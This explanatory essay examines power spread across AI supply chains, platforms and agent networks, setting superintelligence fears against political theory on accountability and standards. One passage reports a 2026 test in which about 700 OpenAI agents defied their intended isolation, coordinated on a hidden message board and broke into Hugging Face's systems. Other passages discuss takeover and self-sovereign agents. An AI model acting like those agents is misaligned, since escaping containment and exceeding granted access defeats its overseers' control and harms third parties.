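# Power spread across networks of algorithms and platforms, and how it can be governed

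## What the worry is, and how it differs from the fear of superintelligence

Diffuse networked power is the capacity to shape people's lives that arises from many connected systems and organisations, none of which decides the result alone. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people who raise the idea usually worry that algorithms, online platforms, their suppliers and AI systems that act on their own may spread decisions so widely that a legislature, court or regulator has nowhere to intervene. A better-known fear is that the makers of a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might lose control of it. People often confuse the two fears, although evidence for one can be irrelevant to the other.

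Suppose a letting agent turns down a tenant based on a score from a screening firm. The firm buys records from data brokers and computes its scores with a model rented from an AI laboratory, which runs the model in another company's data centres. An insurer had also told the agent the lowest score it would cover. If the tenant asks who refused her, each of these businesses can truthfully name another. If the agent switches to a rival screening firm, that firm may rent the same model.

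The businesses in this invented case belong to an AI supply chain, the network of organisations that provide the chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications behind an AI product. A hub is an organisation or system with far more connections than most others in its network. A chokepoint is a hub that others cannot avoid using, so whoever controls it can cut them off or set terms. If a thousand screening firms rent the laboratory's model, the laboratory is a hub, but it is a chokepoint only if no other model would do. Governments have reason to care about the difference because a chokepoint gives its owner power over customers and may also give a regulator an intervention point, a place in a system where an action by someone with authority changes the outcome.

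Open-weight models and agent networks make intervention points harder to find. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, writing code or sending messages, with little human direction. Many agents, often with different owners, form an agent network when they deal with one another directly, and there may be no owner who sees the whole exchange.

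### Four claims that can come apart

Someone who complains that nobody controls the algorithms may be making any of four claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

The dispersal claim is that many parties produce the outcome. The number of parties is not enough to establish this, because a supermarket can have thousands of suppliers and still be controlled by one board of directors. An outcome would count against the claim if investigators could trace it to one party that could have produced a different result alone, for instance by changing a ranking rule or a price.

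The responsibility claim is that nobody answers for the outcome. Political theorists call the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people each contributed a part, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If a court holds one contributor liable, and that contributor then pays or behaves differently, the claim fails in that case. Product liability law does this with goods that dozens of firms helped to make, so someone can be held responsible even when many contributed. A company that made a decision alone can also avoid responsibility by blaming its software vendor.

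The leverage claim is that no single act changes the outcome for long. A single act, such as a ban or a cut in supply, would be evidence against the claim if the outcome then changed and stayed changed. If a regulator closes a service and the same activity is back within a month under other names, the regulator had an effect but not much leverage.

The authority claim is that democratic bodies lack the power or the speed to act. It would be weakened if a legislature, court or regulator used its existing powers and secured compliance before the harm spread. Authority is easy to confuse with leverage. If a chip supplier could stop a system tomorrow, but no law lets a government order it to, there is leverage without democratic authority. The complaint is then about private power, since someone is in charge.

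The full worry combines all four claims. Dispersal alone is not unusual. Markets are dispersed, and governments still tax and regulate them.

### Three pictures of lost control

"Losing control of AI" covers at least three situations, which differ in who ends up with the power.

| Picture | Who holds power | How people lose control | What a remedy would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway superintelligence | An AI system, or many copies of one acting together | The system pursues goals its makers did not intend and is too capable for them to correct or stop | Research on making AI systems follow human intentions, tests before release, a slower pace of development |
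| Concentrated power | A few firms or people, perhaps allied with a state | The owners keep control of the AI, and everyone else loses control of the owners | Competition law, public or cooperative ownership, enforceable duties on the owners |
| A network with nobody in charge | No party in particular | Each party makes a locally sensible choice, and the choices add up to a result that nobody chose and nobody can easily reverse | Rules for the connections: liability, shared standards, records of who did what, the power to disconnect |

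Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew part of this distinction in a 145-page paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reported that the paper sorts severe harms into deliberate misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that an AI takes actions its programmers did not intend. Structural risks come from agents interacting, "with no one system at fault". If that classification is sound, a laboratory could make all its agents behave as intended and still not have dealt with the risks that arise when agents interact.

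The pictures can also lead to one another or overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, fears above all that companies will lose control of superintelligent systems. But in an interview cited in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026), he said that keeping control would also be a problem, because a tiny group of people would then hold more concentrated power than any in history. In his view, solving the control problem would lead directly to the situation in the second row of the table. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over institutions through many small handovers to AI without a takeover, combines the first and third rows.

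Remedies can conflict with each other. Licensing a handful of laboratories makes dangerous models easier to supervise, though it also entrenches those laboratories. Publishing a model's parameters weakens their position but removes the only place where someone could have switched the model off. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, addresses at least the first of these problems. It recommends that governments prepare for AI that automates AI research, and one of its tests for any measure is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse, for instance one that concentrates power in a few companies.

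### Where the superintelligence concern stands in late 2026

The usual route to a runaway superintelligence is recursive self-improvement. An AI system does the research that produces a better AI system, which does the next round of research faster, and so on until people can no longer follow or correct what is happening. Reporting from Silicon Valley in August, the historian Timothy Garton Ash found experts there who expected such a takeoff within a couple of years (*Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, 2026).

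The laboratories now treat the prospect as a practical matter. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he broadly expects AGI around 2030 and sees 2029 as possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from his laboratory, describes human-level AI as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations and studies what would follow it. One route to superintelligence it considers is AI that improves its own design. The report describes a sudden takeoff as unlikely but does not rule out runaway acceleration. According to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026), the leaders of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays that Google opened in September, see a risk that future self-learning systems will be harder to control.

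Some industry leaders have proposed remedies for the danger they fear. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that Hassabis wants an American-led standards body to which developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but passing the tests could later become a condition of deployment in the United States. If the situation looked grave enough, developers might slow down together. The same week, other industry leaders backed parts of a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to restrain the pace of frontier development.

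Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they find it much less clear how far such automation would speed up AI capabilities or create severe risks. The disagreement is about whether automating a laboratory's work would start an accelerating loop, or whether limits on chips, data or experiments would hold it back. The famous probabilities of doom help very little in settling this. Garton Ash repeats the 50 per cent chance of human extinction that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gave to an interviewer, along with Hinton's explanation that he chose the figure because he had no idea how to estimate the real one. The figure therefore reflects ignorance about the risk, which is no reason for complacency.

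In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a group of its agents an impossible task in a test environment with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Burg and Jekielek report that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them then joined in breaking out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no technical expertise and dislike extinction forecasts, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it sensibly accepts that the danger is real, since software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Volition probably doesn't matter to the control concern, because the agents acted together to do something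 harmful that no human had approved.

As of late 2026, serious people fear superintelligence, with partial evidence for the first step of their argument and not much for the last. One can take diffuse power seriously without refuting that argument.

### A critic of superintelligence who describes an elite

Many critics do want to refute the fear of superintelligence. Among the most forceful is James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork and author of *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He notes that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it. He argues that the warnings make these people look like reluctant guardians of humanity who must have huge investment, light regulation and the final say. Meanwhile, he says, public attention drifts away from harms that already exist, such as warehouse workers having their movements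 timed by handheld devices, or content moderators suffering trauma for low pay. He adds that forecasters have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that the date keeps moving, so it remains close enough to justify spending now but far enough off to postpone accountability.

Much of this argument is about who benefits from a belief, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. O'Sullivan partly concedes this when he says that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and later helped more grounded research. His point about forecasts that keep slipping is stronger, because a long record of failed predictions is a reason to discount the next one. But that point is weaker than it once was if AI systems are already taking over parts of AI research.

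O'Sullivan replaces the story of a single all-powerful machine with an oligarchy, rather than with power scattered through a network. He calls the structure "feudal", with decisions in the hands of "a small corporate elite". His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's dominant funder and its cloud provider, and it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman came back and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that Microsoft's leverage decided the outcome.

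In terms of hubs, the company in this case held something close to a chokepoint. The case goes against both the dispersal and leverage claims, because a few identifiable parties produced the outcome and one offer of jobs changed it. O'Sullivan does support a version of the authority claim, because he thinks talk of urgency and special expertise has persuaded citizens not to govern. But he regards that as a political choice which citizens can reverse. His remedies include public or cooperative ownership of computing power, a say for workers in how algorithms manage them, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over facial recognition. All of these depend on there being an owner to bargain with or a decision to reverse.

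Rejecting the fear of superintelligence therefore does not justify the fear of the ownerless network, which could be mistaken even if O'Sullivan is entirely right.

### Guéhenno and the owners who are not masters

Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a French diplomat who once ran the United Nations' peacekeeping operations, comes much nearer to denying that the owners are in charge. In *Why Democracy vs. Autocracy Misses the Point*, Guéhenno (2022) says that power increasingly lies with algorithms that humans first set to learn and change themselves, and that these then evolve in ways nobody predicts. He does not say that the owners of Google, Facebook or Amazon have no power, but that they are therefore not masters of our destiny "in the same sense as previous corporate titans". The phrase often linked to him, that algorithms have "a life of their own", is a paraphrase by Wendell Wallach (2022), in *The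 battle between autocracy and democracy has blinded us*, and it makes his position sound more mystical than it is.

Guéhenno explained his reasoning more fully in an interview that Carnegie Council (2022) published two weeks earlier. He said people now produce so much data that managing it without algorithms would take half the world's population to manage the other half. Whoever collects the data must therefore rely on algorithms to use it, and those algorithms are self-learning. This applies to dictators too. The Chinese Communist Party may gather vast amounts of information about its citizens, but no central committee decides what the right algorithm is. Guéhenno also asked whether a committee that approves an algorithm that keeps changing has approved only the first version or everything the algorithm later becomes, a question regulators still have trouble with.

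Wallach, an ethicist and a colleague of Guéhenno's at the Carnegie Council, agrees that technology is overwhelming old forms of government but thinks Guéhenno overrates algorithms and underrates their owners. Algorithms may be indecipherable, he replies, but they have no minds of their own and remain "vehicles of influence" for the companies that shape and deploy them. He points to China, where the government was able to identify someone in charge. It cracked down on its technology giants, cut their market value dramatically and made Jack Ma, until then the country's most powerful capitalist, all but invisible.

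The two men seem to mean different things by control. Guéhenno means the ability to predict what a self-learning system will do next, which its owner often lacks. Wallach means the power to retrain the system, sell it or turn it off, which the same owner has. Both can be right, just as a dog's owner can control it without being able to predict it. In Guéhenno's favour, a firm that depends on a recommendation algorithm for its income cannot switch it off without ruining itself. Even so, his argument bears mostly on the responsibility and authority claims. It shows why an owner might plead ignorance and why a regulator's approval might become outdated, but not that many parties share the decision or that no single act would change it.

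Another of Wallach's arguments does not fit just one of the three pictures in the table. He argues that social media has fragmented public debate, and that a fragmented public cannot gather the momentum to regulate technology companies. The companies did not plan this, and their owners disagree about politics, but they all have an interest in letting it continue. If he is right, an unplanned effect is protecting a few identifiable firms. Power could then be concentrated, and the authority claim could be true partly because of the network.

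Guéhenno suggests the central bank as a model, though he does not claim to know which institutions would cope. Politicians set a central bank a goal, such as stable prices, and experts pursue it. Guéhenno also wants different societies to try different arrangements, so that people can see which ones work.

### Many minds, and how many owners

Several recent writers don't separate the network from superintelligence, because they think the network may be the superintelligence. *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, from the American research organisation RAND, makes the boldest version of this claim, that a distributed superintelligence "is already here". On this account, millions of models, agents and applications behind the few most advanced models are spreading faster than any government can track. Their power comes less from brilliance than from ordinary properties of software,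 which costs little to copy, works fast and has an extraordinary memory. As the models and agents multiply and coordinate, they gain collective capabilities that no single model has, and rules that apply only to leading laboratories miss most of this system.

For a collection of AI systems to count as a superintelligence, its parts must work together well enough to pursue something. It isn't enough that the collection can do more than any one member, since that has been true of every large city for centuries. A long list of capable parts does not show that they work together in this way. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025), which also takes seriously the idea that general intelligence could emerge from distributed systems, conceded that existing examples, including coordinated traffic signals and a team of specialised game-playing programs, lacked the necessary agency. Agents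 have improved since then, and the summer's incident showed that they can coordinate, but it involved only one company's agents on one task. RAND's description better supports the more modest conclusion that a government that regulates a few laboratories will have less leverage than it supposes, if open-weight models are as widespread and as little controlled as RAND reports.

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, is more hopeful. It proposes that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, and that people must learn to orchestrate and govern the resulting mix of agents and humans. Two of the three work at Google and Benjamin Bratton is a visiting researcher there, though Infobae notes that the institute's essays express their authors' views, not the company's. An earlier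 paper by Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas with the sociologist James Evans, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), goes further and calls the vision of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption.

They offer two kinds of evidence. The first concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In experiments that the paper summarises, models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate among several points of view within those steps, although their developers had rewarded them only for accuracy. When researchers amplified the debate, the models got more hard problems right. The second is historical. Language, writing and bureaucracy each made humanity more capable by connecting minds, and a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the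 economy that his accounts kept running. They infer that the next leap in capability will also be social.

"Almost certainly" is too strong. A debate inside a model's reasoning takes place in one model, trained by one company. The historical leaps happened among creatures that cannot copy themselves, but agents, as the paper points out, can split into duplicates and recombine their results. A million copies of one model might behave more like one mind acting in many places than like a city of separate people. The argument makes it plausible that capability will come from many interacting systems, but leaves open whether they would be easier to control than a single machine.

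Evans and colleagues rightly do not assume that the network will govern itself. They compare their proposal to a courtroom, which works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and an AI in the judicial branch might check the executive branch's risk assessments. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. Their proposal suits a network that already contains strong public bodies. It does not explain how a weak regulator would get such systems or the power to act on their findings.

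Much of the confusion in these debates comes from counting agents when the question is who owns them. The thousand agents that broke into Hugging Face divided the work among themselves as a swarm, but they all belonged to OpenAI. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay on the incident, points out that their parameters never left OpenAI's own computers, so as a last resort someone could have found the right machines and cut the power.

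The essay predicts that this will change sooner or later with the arrival of "self-sovereign" agents, a term it takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors. Such agents would decide for themselves what to do, pay for their own computing, move between providers and adapt to new conditions. They would have no corporate owner and no single physical location. They would be the clearest case of the leverage claim, but so far they are a forecast. The essay may also overstate how free they would be, since they would still depend on the providers they pay.

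In *Agent networks* (2026), Mark Neely, an AI governance adviser in Sydney, concludes from the DeepMind Institute essay that if capability comes from the way people wire many models together, a named person should answer for the wiring, whatever fills each role inside it. This is sound advice for a system that one company assembled, and a regulator could enforce it. But a network that forms among agents with different owners may have had no designer to name. A regulator would then have to start by questioning the companies that rent out the computers and handle the payments.

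## Arguments from political theory about power that nobody holds

Political theorists described power that nobody holds long before AI agents existed, and many of them had government offices in mind. Much of what people now say about algorithms repeats their arguments, usually without the premises. The premises matter because most of the arguments support only one or two of the four claims.

### Rule by Nobody

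The ancient Greeks sorted governments by who ruled: one person in a monarchy, a few in an oligarchy, the best in an aristocracy, the many in a democracy. The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought the list needed a new entry. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, described bureaucracy as "the rule by Nobody". Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A tyranny is a government that does not have to account for itself.
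2. In a bureaucracy, decisions come out of an intricate system of offices, and citizens cannot hold any person or group in it responsible.
3. Bureaucracy is therefore the most tyrannical government of all, since there is nobody left whom citizens could even ask for an answer.

Hannah Arendt argued that people can be unfree even without a ruler. She called this "a tyranny without a tyrant" in a passage that The New York Review of Books later reprinted. She also warned that people will find violence more attractive when they have nobody to argue with and nowhere to take a grievance.

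Arendt's conclusion that rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical form of government follows if tyranny means only that rulers don't have to answer for what they do. It doesn't follow if tyranny also means cruelty, since most people would rather deal with a faceless housing office than with Stalin. For networks, the more important part of her argument is the factual premise that under rule by Nobody there is no one who can be asked to answer. Arendt did not think this made such rule immovable, though it is easy to read the premise that way. She argued that an institution's power comes from the number of people who support it, and that the institution decays when they stop. Her example was the French student revolt of 1968, in which the students wanted only to challenge the universities, but the power of the government and of the huge party bureaucracies collapsed. President de Gaulle had to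 win the army's support with concessions because commands were no longer enough.

So Arendt argues for the responsibility claim but supplies evidence against the leverage claim. She allowed for one exception, an army of robot soldiers, which would need no human support and would let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. In that case, though, someone would clearly be in charge.

Arendt's second premise resembles the problem of many hands, which the American theorist Dennis Thompson named. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) sets out the reasoning behind the problem and argues against it. That reasoning starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted knowingly and willingly. But many officials contribute, in many different ways, to almost everything a modern state does, so it seems that nobody can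 say which of them is responsible.

When many people contribute to a harm, one common response is to blame whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known. Another is to blame the whole organisation, so that no individual is held responsible. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to examine officials individually and test their excuses. "Someone else would have done it anyway" is an excuse about causes, while "I didn't know" and "I had no choice" are about knowledge and will. An excuse may be good, or it may only reduce the blame. An engineer who signs a safety certificate without reading it is still responsible for signing it, even if a colleague would have signed it otherwise. Under these tests, one person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people took part.

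If Thompson is right, the problem of many hands makes it hard, but far from impossible, to hold people responsible. The harder cases are those in which everyone has a good excuse. Thompson returned to these cases in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), focusing on the people who design and oversee an organisation. If its structure keeps producing harm that no individual could have foreseen, someone could still have had the job of noticing the pattern and changing the structure.

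Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, carried the problem over to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. She identified four barriers to accountability:

- **Many hands.** Many people and companies build a system, so each can point to the others.
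- **Bugs.** People treat faults in software as a fact of life, like bad weather, so a fault seems to be nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, and the search for a responsible person stops there.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim the rights of an owner, while their licences disclaim responsibility for harm.

Nissenbaum concludes that victims may find nobody answerable even when somebody was negligent. Almost thirty years later, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) wrote in *Automatic Authorities* that the problem of diffuse accountability she had described was still entirely relevant. But only the first barrier comes from the number of people involved. The other three are habits and legal arrangements, which Nissenbaum wanted to change. She proposed professional standards of care, and strict liability for some software, under which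 a producer pays for harm even if nobody can prove negligence.

### Control without commands

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze described a kind of control that needs no office or staff in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), which is a few pages long and more a sketch than an argument. He argued, roughly, that schools, factories and prisons used to control people by enclosing them in one place at a time. These enclosures are breaking down, and networked computers can track people and adjust their options continuously, wherever they are. Control therefore no longer depends on walls or on a supervisor who gives orders. Deleuze borrowed an example from Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where an electronic card opens the barriers between districts but might not work on some days or between certain hours. In this city, the computer that tracks everyone's position matters far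 more than the barriers.

*The New Control Society*, a New Atlantis essay on how networks changed politics, adds that such control feels like choice. Its writer sees a fountain pen in a television drama and searches for it. Advertising software records his interest, more and more pens appear in his feed, and eventually he buys one. Hobbyists, shops and advertising firms each pursue their own aims through shared technical standards, and no cartel directs them.

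The example is good evidence of dispersed power, though little is at stake in it. Guattari's city is more frightening, but power there is less dispersed, since somebody presumably writes the rules for the cards. Deleuze gives a reason to think that laws aimed at orders and prohibitions will miss much of the control people now live under, but he does not show that nobody holds that control.

Alexander Galloway, an American media theorist, argued in *Protocol* (2004) that a network with no centre can still be controlled through its protocols, the technical rules that machines must follow to exchange data. Anyone may connect a machine to the internet without asking permission, but only if the machine follows the protocols, which also limit what it can do once connected. Galloway also noted that the internet is partly centralised. The system that translates names into numerical addresses is organised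 as a tree, and whoever controls the root could in principle make a whole country's sites unreachable by name.

### A standard that nobody can afford to leave

Galloway explains why people must follow a protocol once they are on the network, but they could presumably leave. In *Network Power* (2008) the legal scholar David Singh Grewal explains why they often can't. His argument applies to languages and currencies as well as to computers:

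1. A standard for dealing with other people becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it.
2. Once enough people use one standard, the alternatives lose their users and so most of their usefulness.
3. Someone who then adopts the dominant standard does so without any threat from anyone, but also without an acceptable alternative.
4. People can therefore be under a power that arose from free choices, including their own, and that nobody commands.

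Suppose a country's letting agents keep tenants' references however they like. A trade association then publishes a free format for tenants' records, and agents adopt it because it saves retyping. One box records "disputes with a previous landlord", which covers both a tenant who wrecked the kitchen and one who won a complaint about damp. Another group later publishes a better format with a separate box for each, but by then all the agents, and the insurers and screening firms they deal with, use the old one.

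An example with invented numbers shows why the agents stay. Let *x* be the share of other agents who use the old format. Using it is worth 1 + 10*x* to an agent, where 1 is the format's quality and 10*x* is the ease of exchanging records. The better format is worth 3 + 10(1 − *x*). When everyone uses the old format, an agent gets 11 by staying and 3 by switching alone, although each would get 13 if they all switched together. An agent gains by switching only if 3 + 10(1 − *x*) is greater than 1 + 10*x*, so *x* must be below 0.6. This means more than two in five of the other agents would have to switch first.

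The gap between 11 and 3 is what Grewal means by power. It is debatable whether this is coercion, since nobody intends it and the agents benefit from the standard, but an agent acting alone is still stuck with it. A law requiring the new format would move everyone at once, and a public housing body that handled half the country's lettings might do the same. The example therefore supports the claim that no single *user* can change the outcome, but not the much stronger claim that no single act can. Grewal contrasted results that accumulate from individual decisions with results that people choose together through politics, and he thought political choice was still possible.

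The sums leave out the tenant, who loses a flat because of the box, while the agents lose nothing. Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, dealt with harms of this sort in *Responsibility for Justice*, which came out in 2011, after her death. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Sandy finds a flat with a rent she could afford, but she cannot raise the deposit and faces homelessness. The people she deals with follow the rules, and some of them are kind.

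Young argues that when many people pursue legitimate aims within accepted rules, their combined actions can put some groups at serious risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. She considers this unjust even though nobody has done a wrong for which a court could convict them. Everyone whose actions contribute to the process therefore shares a responsibility to change it. She calls this responsibility forward-looking because its purpose is to get people to act together in future, without first proving guilt. How much someone should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. For the tenant format, the trade association has the power, the insurers benefit, and the tenants have an interest in change and perhaps a union that could organise it.

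In the foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that Young lets people off too lightly. Someone who has a responsibility to act and does nothing for years should at some point be to blame for that. The objection seems right, and Young could accept it without losing much. A more difficult problem arises when nobody in particular can organise the change. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, says that critics of social structures routinely struggle to explain how a structure will change and whose job it is to change it. Young's four considerations narrow down who should act, but they can still leave a very large group.

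### Decisions nobody can check, and clerks who cannot change them

Algorithms can make it harder for people to know what they are supposed to change. The philosopher John Danaher built on this difficulty in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government through algorithms. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in the process and understand it, and that governments increasingly rely on systems that leave little room for either. He concluded that this threatens the legitimacy of government, even if the systems decide well. He adapted the reasoning from David Estlund, who argued against rule by experts on the grounds that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and accommodating them, for instance by making them more transparent. He was pessimistic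 about both, because resistance gives up real benefits and transparency may still leave most people unable to follow what the system does.

The first premise is demanding, since few citizens understand even how a central bank sets interest rates. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues for a more workable version. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have the right to decide and are acting within their rules, but not everyone must be able to follow every decision. He imagines a town that picks a hundred litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of it. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick something up cannot show that the town appointed her, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. On this view, opacity threatens democracy mainly when it prevents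 people from checking who decided and by what rules. A government can avoid this by keeping the right records, even for a model that nobody fully understands.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes a more everyday failure, the accountability sink, an arrangement that hands a decision to a policy or computer system so that no human seems to have made it. For example, a passenger whose airline has given away her seat complains to a gate employee who did not write the policy and may not depart from it. Davies's premises are that people can answer for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, and that large organisations routinely put people who cannot change anything in front of the public. If complaints never reach anyone who can change the policy, nobody in the organisation answers for it and the organisation has no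 way to learn that the policy is wrong.

The letting agent's clerk is in the same position when she tells the tenant that the form has only one box. Davies thinks that some sinks are deliberate and others are accidents of design. The New Atlantis goes further and predicts that they will form by themselves wherever shared protocols coordinate people, because nobody then has a duty to look after the whole. This is plausible, but people can create such a duty. The trade association, for example, could appoint someone to hear tenants' complaints and give her the power to correct a record.

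### Lazar's objection: one person can change the feed

Lazar thinks it is wrong to compare algorithms to languages or markets, as many of these arguments do, because nobody can change a language or a market just by deciding to. A large platform has the reach of a language, but its leaders can change how it treats people, as a broker or matchmaker can with a limited number of clients. They can therefore change, on their own, the terms on which billions of people deal with one another. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising material. Lazar concludes that such platforms are "discrete actors", not the accidental result of many uncoordinated choices, so critics can say who is responsible and what they should do.

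Lazar judges how large this power is by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how much one party, A, can affect another, scope is how much of the other's life that power reaches, and concentration is "how many people A has power over", with what degree and scope in each case. A small effect on each person can still be a great deal of power, since someone who can shift every voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent may decide a close election.

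His most striking case is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the past, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers which definition of fairness to use.

This counts as governing on Lazar's definition, which is choosing the basic rules that make an institution or community what it is, putting them into practice and seeing that people keep to them. A company can do this without passing a law or threatening anyone. To show this, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose designers have made its rules impossible to break, so nobody there gives or obeys orders. It still makes sense to ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. The example is a good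 answer to Deleuze because it shows that control without commands can have an owner. That owner may also find it easier to stay hidden.

A defender of the dispersal claim can reply that Lazar's measure counts how many people each powerful party has power over, but not how many powerful parties have power over each person. The tenant is subject to an insurer, a screening firm and an AI laboratory. Each may have power over millions of people and still be unable to settle her case alone. So power can be highly concentrated by Lazar's measure and also dispersed. COMPAS fits this reply fairly well, because a judge still makes the decision. Lazar excludes tools that only inform a judge from his category of platforms and other intermediaries, so his conclusion about "discrete actors" does not automatically cover such tools.

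Owners may also be unable to control what they have built. Lazar concedes that results are often unintended, and he thinks some AI systems exercise power themselves when their designers can neither foresee nor control their decisions. He points to the first list of principles that Anthropic used to train its model Claude. The principles were unranked, and they overlapped and conflicted, so the model had to do much of the interpreting when it refused a user's request. Lazar adds that this does not make the model morally responsible. But the example again raises Guéhenno's worry that the person who can alter a system may not know what it will become.

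Competition limits owners too. As The New Atlantis points out, when TikTok built a more compelling feed, rival platforms had to copy it or lose their users. A chief executive can change a platform's feed immediately, but may have to reverse the change later if it drives users to a rival.

These replies qualify Lazar's objection but don't defeat it. The claim that power is dispersed looks wrong for the feeds and search engines he has in mind, since someone can change the result and everyone knows roughly who. The remaining complaint is about authority, which Lazar illustrates with the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the Board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because the company decided it should, and the people it governs never authorised it.

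### Standards have authors

In the New Atlantis essay's own history of protocols, many people decide things, even though the essay says of protocols, "No one decides. No one is in charge." Technical committees and trade associations wrote the standards for shipping containers, air cargo and accounting, often without any government requiring it. In the essay's best example, as the former engineer Steve Yegge remembers it, Jeff Bezos ordered every team at Amazon around 2002 to exchange data only through defined interfaces. His order gave Amazon the shape of a decentralised network. The essay accepts that the exercise of power begins when someone designs the protocol.

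During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple developed the Bluetooth protocol that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones, so two identifiable companies set a standard that nearly everyone had to use. They chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made this choice, though he does not claim that the companies weighed privacy against public health wrongly.

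There are two good replies. The first is that many people contribute to a committee's decision, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Thompson's tests help with this, because the minutes may show who voted for the box about disputes and whether anyone had warned them. The second is that how far responsibility is split among AI suppliers has to be measured.

The other, more serious reply is that people who wrote a standard may be unable to change it. Some standards, like the hashtag, grew out of common use, and nobody maintains them. Others were written by people who deliberately gave up control. *Are Networks Democratic?* (Prewitt, 2021) uses the example of blockchains, which are shared ledgers, such as the one behind Bitcoin, that many computers keep in step by running the same code. A government can cut off access to a blockchain or punish people for using it, but Prewitt says it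 cannot change the rules of an existing one, "because no one can". This is slightly too strong, as he admits. Users can copy the code and start a rival version with new rules, and someone with overwhelming computing power can sometimes push a network to change. But these methods are crude, and no legislature can use them to amend a single clause of the rules.

The objection therefore holds for standards that an organisation still maintains, which probably include most of those that matter in commerce. The association that maintains the tenant's format could add the second box in the next version, and agents could use it without leaving the network. A regulator could order the association to make the change. If nobody maintains a standard, the regulator would have to deal with its users or their suppliers.

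### Whether dispersed power protects democracy

Some people accept that power has spread out and welcome it. Constitutions deliberately divide power among branches and regions, and polycentric governance, rule by several overlapping authorities, draws on the same idea. For technology, the usual evidence is the early internet. Konstantinos Komaitis, who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, presents a careful version of the argument in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026). To dominate a communications network, someone has to control who may enter it or publish on it, and no single party controlled either on the early internet. People could connect without permission, copy and alter what others had built, and leave. Power was therefore open to challenge and, above all, reversible. Komaitis thinks this design favoured democracy without guaranteeing it.

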